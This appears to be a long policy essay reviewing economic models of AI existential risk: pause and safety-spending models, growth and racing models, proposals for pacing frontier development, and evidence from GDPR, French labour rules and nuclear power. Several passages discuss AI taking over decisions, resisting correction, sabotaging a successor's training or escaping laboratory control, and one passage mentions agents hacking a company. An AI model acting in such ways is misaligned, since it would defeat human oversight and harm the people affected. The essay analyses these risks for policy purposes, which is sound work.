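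He also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by about 10% for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of five and 13 years, which cut the hazard to 0.6% and 0.27%, but in many other cases the best choice was no pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results. The program had searched for the best answer near its starting point instead of the best answer overall, and with corrected code some pause was worthwhile in more cases. He left the old table in place, so readers who quote it will understate the case for pausing.

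The correction doesn't show that a real pause would work. Houlden himself says that waiting is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety at the same time.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income should go toward making it less dangerous. He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. Jones concludes only that people accept large costs to avoid risks of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

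American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Whether to spend close to that much depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk.

In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and this risk arises only once, at the end of a ten-year period. Half of the risk cannot be removed at any price. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, with diminishing returns. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

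Changing one assumption at a time puts the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk between 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if the planner also cares about one future generation. More effective spending can lower the best share. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share would fall to 12.5%, because less spending would remove most of that risk.

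Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk was very low and spending did little to reduce it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline prevents about three dollars' worth of expected deaths. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would prevent only 30 cents' worth, so the planner should not spend it.

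The calculation uses a fairly standard value of life, but its return on safety spending is a guess. There may not be enough good researchers or useful projects to absorb even 1% of GDP. If a few cheap measures could remove most of the risk that spending can reduce, the right amount to spend would be far smaller than Jones's figure, although the case for spending it would be stronger.

### Speed as a way out of danger

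Jones's model assumes that the world is safe without AI, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that technologies such as nuclear weapons already make it dangerous. They argue that faster progress across the whole economy usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself.

In the simplest version, all the danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Total risk X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides of January 2025 rewrite that sum over levels of technology instead of years:

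X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving faster shrinks every term.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.5% risk of extinction each year until it passes through a dangerous stage and reaches safety. If the stage lasts 80 years, the chance of surviving it is 67%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 40 years and the chance is 82%. If progress stops halfway, the risk continues forever and extinction is eventually certain.

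Faster progress can still raise the danger in the next few years, because risky technologies arrive sooner. In this model, then, people who care mainly about the near future have a reason to slow down, while those who care about humanity's ultimate survival have a reason to speed up, which is roughly the opposite of how the two sides usually argue. If no safe stage lies ahead, a temporary burst of speed makes no difference to ultimate survival.

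Wealth also affects how much a society spends on safety. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so its risks grow with its economy. As people get richer, they value their lives more and give up more consumption for safety, and at some point the risk starts to fall. Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity* describes this rise and fall as an inverted U. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution, which often rises and then falls as countries develop. People who expect growth also have more reason to reduce risk now, because they have a better future to protect.

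### What the argument assumes about policy

The wealth effect works only if someone turns people's willingness to pay for safety into actual safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who sets safety policy optimally, though not necessarily one who cares much about the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety policy instead follows a schedule that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard equals the level of technology multiplied by a policy term that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero, even though safety policy improves at the same rate.

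AI policy in 2026 looks more like this example than like what an optimal planner would do. Legislatures sit on fixed calendars, and training auditors takes years, even when AI models improve quickly. A government that cited the paper to justify repealing frontier safety rules would be removing what makes growth safe in the paper's model. It would have a better case for speeding up growth in general while keeping those rules.

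Rivalry between countries is another problem. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, a commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries that fear being conquered may spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Two rich countries in a race can therefore fail to spend on safety even if both want it.

The 2024 paper also limits its claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, meaning faster progress in every field at once. The claim does not cover speeding up AI alone, which might bring vaccines and better defences sooner, or might create new dangers without improving defences.

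### Where transition risk weakens the case

Transition risk comes from making each advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let its hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1).

When ζ is 1, speed doesn't directly affect the total risk, because humanity runs the same dangerous experiments, only sooner. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, because running experiments side by side is more dangerous than learning from each one before starting the next. For frontier AI, ζ seems likely to be above 1, since developers who release models faster have less time to study each one.

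Most real cases mix the two kinds of risk. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.02 to X and transition risk contributes 0.08. Halving the speed would double the state risk and halve the transition risk, reducing the total from 0.10 to 0.08, the lowest possible total. Doubling the speed would raise the total to 0.17. If the two contributions were swapped, doubling the speed would be best. Stopping completely would be fatal in either case, because the state risk would never end.

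In the newest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". That rate can still be well below the current one, as in the example above. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took the conclusion as a reason to accelerate and told executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting" and has to be outrun. But it also quotes a passage in which the economists say that faster growth increases transition risk when ζ is above 1.

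The paper makes a strong case against stopping technology permanently but a much weaker one against slowing frontier AI for a year or two, because little state risk would probably build up in that time (about 0.2 percentage points over two years if the background risk is 0.1% a year).

### Scenarios in which AI takes over

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the danger into steps. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. They give the probability p1 to the arrival of AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, p2 to its taking over the main decisions, p3 to its having the wrong goals, and p4 to its resisting correction if its goals start out right but later prove harmful. Then

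p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If every step has a 50% probability, the total is about 19%. The formula helps locate disagreements. Two people who both estimate 20% may disagree completely about whether AI will take over or whether its goals will be good, and so should want different policies.

Jones treats the danger as a single event when AI is adopted, whereas Growiec and Prettner also allow for disasters that come later. An AI might pursue too narrow a version of human welfare and neglect something people need to live, such as fresh water. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they are lethal. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

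They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI-driven growth of 5% to 40%. With 30% growth, a discount rate of 3% and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. (The text gives 0.0028%, but the table gives a probability of 0.0028.) With log utility, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%, and would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. With a coefficient of 1.5, extinction would have to come at least 196 years after the takeover.

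The very low acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on the assumed value of life. Working backwards from the paper's tables puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which people die, which looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk to about 16%.

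Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Jones's spending model supports that conclusion better than their own tables do, because it includes a rough estimate of what the money would achieve.

These models also assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would slow growth down. If people could stay in charge and still get growth of, say, 5% a year, the choice would be much less stark. A government might then do more good by keeping people in control than by choosing between developing AI at full speed and not developing it at all.

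### What invented numbers can show

A government can't rely on a model with made-up inputs to decide what level of risk to accept. Jones gets an acceptable risk of 33% or 4% for the same technology and the same danger, and the 16% and 0.28% above differ only in the value assigned to a life. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as the conclusion of economics is also choosing the assumption that produced it.

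The models are more useful for testing arguments. The argument for hurrying because AI will make people rich assumes that more wealth keeps making people better off, almost without limit. The argument that AI will improve medicine is stronger because it holds even if people are highly risk-averse, but it depends on AI lengthening lives much sooner than other research would. Anyone who argues that it is safe to stop for good has to show that the world is already safe, which nobody has done.

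All of these planners also differ from any real government in that they act for everyone, face no rivals, and know the size of the danger before they choose. Models in which regulators have to learn about the danger as they go can lead to quite different policy recommendations.

Some of the missing numbers would be worth trying to measure, especially how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes and how quickly the danger falls during a pause. Jones had so little evidence about the first that he ran simulations in which spending a full year's GDP on safety work removed anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk.

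## Models of pacing, learning and racing

Unlike Jones's planner, a real government has to decide how fast AI should advance while it is still finding out how dangerous the technology is. Some economists think this uncertainty is a reason to go slowly, and others think it is a reason to start early. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

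*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may also do harm through misuse. Society learns about the harm over time. On these assumptions, it should adopt the technology gradually and, in most cases, at an increasing pace.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 20% chance of showing signs of it in any given year. After five years without such signs, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25%, and after ten years to about 10%. Holding back at first reduces productivity somewhat but avoids harm that may be hard to undo, and each year without signs of danger justifies wider use.

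Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the damage it could cause is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. People who favour deregulation usually treat rapid improvement as a reason to adopt the technology quickly.

Firms left alone choose the wrong pace because they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy may be a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. Those limits are close to the application rules that deregulators want to repeal. The paper only weakly supports frontier safety rules, because limits on use would do little about a model that escapes human control in the laboratory that trained it.

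Joshua Gans, another economist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025 by assuming that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Under that assumption, a technology that nobody uses would stay at 50% forever in the example above. Early adoption reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

Gans's assumption fits most everyday uses of AI. Courts learned from lawyers' filings that chatbots invent legal cases, and a hospital can switch off a diagnostic program it dislikes. But his argument doesn't easily apply to a system that might seize control, since nobody could withdraw it after the first serious failure. His argument is therefore stronger against application rules than against frontier safety rules.

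### An adjustable speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm would keep an unusually large share of the gains. It may also know more about the danger than the regulator does.

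The regulator uses only its own information to work out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, then makes that path a cap. The firm may stay below the cap without paying anything, but may never exceed it. The cap changes with the evidence. For instance, it might let a developer use four times as much compute in its next training run after clean test results, but allow no increase after a serious incident.

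In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't and goes up to the cap. Society then gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short of the cap, its own information must have made going further look unattractive even to a firm that is keen to take risks, so society benefits from its caution too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees a better worst case. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the cap is the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to replace. That matters because developers will ignore a strict rule if they expect the government to waive it.

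The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a government that knew how a firm learns might do better on average with some other rule. The model also has only one firm, with no rival. Most importantly, it doesn't determine where the cap should be, and a regulator who thinks AI is safe would set a very loose one. Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote that in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Under their rule, a regulator who learned something alarming from such an incident would lower the cap it had planned.

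### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the most detailed set of options for slowing AI development. The group is a forecasting organisation that expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically and considers the result very dangerous. The paper describes four options, from easiest to hardest.

The easiest option is a temporary pause. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training new models. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their human researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

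A second option sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the safety share. This would discourage them from using that share to improve their models, because competitors could use the results too.

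The third option limits which models companies may use to automate their research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. It also delays when an AI could sabotage its successor's training. The AI Futures Project would adopt either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

Under the last option, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's existential risk, and the government would cap it at, say, 1% a month. The group thinks this would work best of the options if governments did it well, since companies could go as fast as they liked whenever they could show it was safe. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a firm it disliked. The cap is also very loose by ordinary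 standards, since American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The group is confident that governments should slow AI development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether governments should do so now, but all support a moderate trial, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety research.

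### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for delay

Supporters of pacing, including Amodei in his September essay, tend to promise that it will make AI much safer and that it won't take long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out when a government could keep both promises. Gan turns the first into a ceiling on the monthly hazard of permanently losing control of AI, and the second into a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

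In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The danger includes state risk, from running the current model, and transition risk, from moving to a stronger one. The scenario starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at practically every mental task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

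The ceiling is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month per company if there are three. Without any safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, at which catastrophe would arrive in about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard rate about 5.8 times.

If the lab puts all its compute into safety and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the lab needs at least 17.2 months to meet the ceiling. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. If research is only half as productive, the lab needs more than 34 months, so it must exceed either the ceiling or the permitted delay. No rule can meet both limits if productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2 / 30) of what Gan assumes.

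A value above 0.57 isn't enough by itself, because a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final model. Gan shows that one plan works at 0.69 and above. In that plan, the lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in this scenario, so after the delay capability research needs only an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Nobody knows whether a workable plan exists between 0.57 and 0.69.

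At a research productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI over five years. This comparison slightly understates the plan's safety because the 75% figure is for fully productive research. With research that productive, the plan leaves a 2% risk.

A 13% loss over five years sounds much milder than the plan would feel. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value of the first two years. The five-year loss is low only because compute keeps growing and most of the value comes near the end. Few AI companies could last 30 months without sales unless a government paid their bills. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

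A milder plan is more realistic. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the lab can stop development for 7.5 months and then give about 39% of its compute to customers. This reduces five-year value by 4.1% and leaves a risk of about 8%, but it still reduces two-year value by about half.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan acknowledges that his inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured them. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the 12 months for a rival to catch up. It also guessed that a well-run system of risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats that as the effect of a year-long pause at the start and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. By this calculation, a month of research with 5% of the lab's compute removes 8.3% of all later danger. The 0.57 of the assumed productivity that he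 says a government needs is therefore a fraction of a number he derived from one group's guess.

People who think the danger is much smaller can still use the model, but the results depend on the ceiling they choose. Gan reran it with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% and 5%, tightening the ceiling in proportion, and got the same thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 each time. If the full-speed risk is 5% and the government keeps the original ceiling, safety research has to halve the final model's danger only about once, which takes a little over three months.

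A ceiling on monthly risk also offers less protection than it seems to. An industry that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The plans above have a much lower chance because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A government concerned about total risk would do better to cap it directly.

A ceiling can raise the risk of catastrophe when safety research is weak. Gan tested this by cutting the productivity of safety research to a quarter of the assumed level while holding the full-speed risk at 75%. The ceiling then delayed development by 52 months and raised the risk by 20 percentage points, because people spent so long living with dangerous models. In the same test, minimum compute shares lowered the risk by 15 points, and an early pause devoted to safety research lowered it by about 20. If safety research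 achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the risk by about five points because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, lingering in a dangerous stage adds risk.

Gan also finds that, in the main scenario, a year's pause works best right at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Early models are not very dangerous to keep running, and what researchers learn from them lowers the risk from then on. Pausing substantially later is best only if both safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. The best start is then month nine, and waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. Bostrom, by contrast, recommended hurrying to AGI and pausing before its full release, and the AI Futures Project also puts the most value on time late in the process, when better AI can help with the safety work. Bostrom assumes a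 much bigger burst of progress once AGI exists, so his view and Gan's don't strictly contradict each other. But Gan's calculation is a reason not to postpone safety work on the grounds that later work will be better.

### What rivals do to each other's caution

Gan represents the rival by a fixed deadline, whereas in racing models the rival reacts. The best-known racing model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between the teams.

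Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth just below s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The other team does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e to win.

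With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4, and to zero if enmity is 0.2. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so a government that wants its companies to be careful can either help them get further ahead or make losing less frightening.

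Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This suggests that rules making companies publish their models' capabilities could increase the danger, although companies could instead report them confidentially to a regulator.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to make it worse off.

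A firm can rationally join a race that it would prefer nobody ran. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, that every firm loses 600 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A firm that builds AGI alone can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600, or −40, so it would rather nobody built it. But if a rival is going ahead, the firm can expect −120 if it stays out and −80 if it joins with an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, and joining adds a chance of the gain. Tan uses similar reasoning in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are both speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global disaster.

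In this example, the second firm's decision can change if joining the race makes the catastrophe more likely, as it does when rivals cut corners to keep up. The firm still joins if its entry raises the risk from 20% to 25%, but if the risk would rise above about 26%, self-interest alone is reason enough to stay out.

Researchers don't agree that fewer competitors are safer. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) presents a model in which two competitors are enough to create the danger and further ones make everyone less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines what everybody does. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, in which more firms make things worse. Given that disagreement, racing models are a poor reason to approve or block a merger between AI labs.

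The 2026 paper has a more useful result for governments that want to speed up the construction of data centres and power plants. In its model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger depends on how many firms there are. Extra compute can make AGI safer when there are only a few firms, because they spend some of it on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Cheaper electricity for AI could therefore reduce or increase the danger, and nobody has measured the quantities that determine the number of firms at which the effect reverses.

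Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can benefit from a believable promise to go slower, because its competitors then have less reason to hurry. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita suggested that firms may support regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That is one possible answer to Trump's question about why an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could hurt them. A publicly funded project that put safety first could also reduce the pressure on private firms to hurry.

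### When a rival makes slowing down pointless

Slowing down achieves little if a rival can overtake during the delay, would take the same dangerous step at least as carelessly, and won't change its speed in response. The world then runs the same risk a few months later, and the careful party has lost its influence over the outcome.

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States isn't in that position with China. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. It also says American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. Racing ahead might just give China a more powerful model to steal, while slowing down to improve security could lengthen the lead at the stage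 that matters most. If China got close, American companies could speed up again.

That is a fair case for a delay of months, but it leaves little room for error. A government can use up a lead only once, and the one-year lead is a guess. If the lead is six months, the minimum productivity of safety research under Gan's formula rises from 0.57 to 0.72, and with no lead it is 0.96.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth paper with Trammell, doubts that an agreement with China could replace the lead. He argued in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, that any arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, because being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. Leonard Dung and a co-author reply in *Against racing to AGI* that people who want their country to race underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would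 gain, and neglect the alternatives.

In the invented example above, what an agreement needs depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is 100, building AGI alone is worth −40 and nobody building it is worth 0, so each side would rather stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped too. The two sides mainly need a way to check on each other. When the prize is 200, building AGI alone is worth +40, so each side is tempted to cheat even if the other complies, and an agreement also needs penalties. Dung's argument fits the first case and Aschenbrenner's fits the second. The more dangerous governments believe AGI to be, the closer their situation is to the first case, so a government that takes the risk seriously has more reason to think an agreement could last.

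Competition between companies inside one country is much easier to manage, because a national law can slow all of them at once. The law would not slow foreign rivals, and how much that matters depends on the length of the delay. A testing rule that delays each new American model by a month would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead over China. A two-year pause would use up all of it, even if China needed a full year to catch up.

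## What regulation did to innovation and safety in other industries

Models of growth and racing depend on assumptions about how much a rule slows progress and how much danger it removes. Researchers can measure some of these effects in industries that governments began regulating long ago. Rules that fall on thousands of small firms have often reduced the number of new products. Safety rules have had more varied results. Airlines became far safer while traffic grew, but American nuclear power almost stopped growing.

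### A privacy law and the missing apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts what firms may do with personal data. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps usually left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. New app launches fell by 47%.

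The vanished apps together had only about 3% of the market, and users barely noticed most of them. The apps that developers never launched may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps nearly as often as failures. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, the higher costs would have deterred only the likely failures. Janßen and colleagues modelled how easily users switch between apps and estimated that the law would eventually cut consumers' benefit from the app market by 32%.

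The weak point of this evidence is the lack of a control group, since the law covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure was between 38% and 50%. The law may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused the losses.

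Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) thought the drop in Android apps came from Google's clean-up of the Play Store rather than from the GDPR. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that didn't work with newer versions of Android, its first clean-up on that scale in ten years. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and about half a million more by the end of April. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring.

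Google's clean-up explains many of the exits well but not the fall in launches, because launches also halved in Apple's store. (Apple had tightened its own rules on copycat apps in 2017, which may have contributed to that fall.) Apps that asked for sensitive data were also about twice as likely to disappear in the first quarter as apps that didn't. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. Those shares are much smaller than the falls in the store, though the survey missed developers who had quit. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but the estimated 32% loss is likely too high because it counts the entire fall in launches as an effect of the law.

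In return, users got somewhat more privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the law to 44% afterwards, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

App counts also don't show changes in which companies succeed. *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade*, a later study of 30 European countries from Thunderbird School of Global Management, found that foreign apps performed better in the EU market after the law than before it. A government can't assume that regulating its market will benefit its own companies.

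### Venture investment after the same law

Investment in start-ups allows a better comparison, because researchers can measure European firms against firms elsewhere. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that European ventures got fewer deals and less money after the regulation took effect in 2018, relative to ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. The effect was largest for new firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers. It was much smaller between 2016, when the EU adopted the law, and 2018.

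The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. A PR Newswire release from DCI, a research group that promoted the work, said the number of monthly deals fell 26.1% and the average amount raised per deal fell 33.8%. If both applied to the same ventures, total investment would have fallen by about 51%. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, citing the published version, reports a 36% drop. The data also end less than a year after GDPR's rollout, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS, so they can't show whether investment recovered.

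Comparing investment in Europe and America can exaggerate the damage to Europe if money moves from one to the other. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $10 million, but the gap between Europe and America widens by $20 million. Some investment seems to have moved this way. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone. Moving investment is a smaller loss to the world than destroying it, but it may be worse for a government worried about falling behind a rival.

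### French firms that stay below 50 employees

French firms take on many extra labour obligations when they reach 50 employees. A firm with 48 employees that invents something useful may have to hire people to sell it, and so reach the threshold. The threshold therefore works like a tax on successful inventions.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the employee threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below it also increased their innovation much less than other firms did. The study covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patents, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank. The drop is good evidence of regulation's effect because firms with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike.

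The national effect is less certain because it comes from a model. In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules lower innovation across the French economy by about 5.4% and cost the equivalent of 2.2% of consumption. All of the harm is to incremental innovation, and when firms under heavier rules do innovate, their innovations tend to be radical.

Many frontier safety rules also have a threshold, usually measured in computing power. A start-up far below it is little affected, but a developer close to it has a reason to stay just under. That behaviour is pure waste under labour rules, but under frontier safety rules it is partly what the government wants, unless the developer can get the same dangerous capability from less compute.

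### Whether strict rules can spur innovation

The business economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make firms more competitive by pushing managers to find cleaner and cheaper methods they had overlooked. Economists have since split his claim in two. The weak version is that rules cause more innovation of the kind they demand. The strong version is that this innovation covers the cost of complying.

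The weak version has fairly good support. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) found that when American industries spent 1% more on complying with pollution rules, they later spent about 0.15% more on research, but their patents did not clearly increase. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the firms it covered, without reducing their other patents.

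The strong version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation makes firms more competitive, has less support. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) found that stricter air-quality rules lowered polluting plants' productivity by about 2.6%, or 4.8% after correcting for biases in the data. Productivity leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, so the rules may still have been worthwhile despite this loss.

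If AI is similar to these other industries, a law that requires outside audits will probably produce better tools for auditing. Its supporters shouldn't promise that it will also make AI companies richer.

### Nuclear power

People who think safety rules can do more harm than good often cite nuclear power. Reactors in the United States became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and utilities cancelled many orders. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

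Regulation explains only part of the rise in US nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" factors such as supervising workers contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings, which hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found much milder increases in many other countries and falling costs in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors.

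Nuclear safety rules targeted a real danger. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building held and the accident caused no detectable deaths. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no comparable containment building. About 30 people died within months, and United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed.

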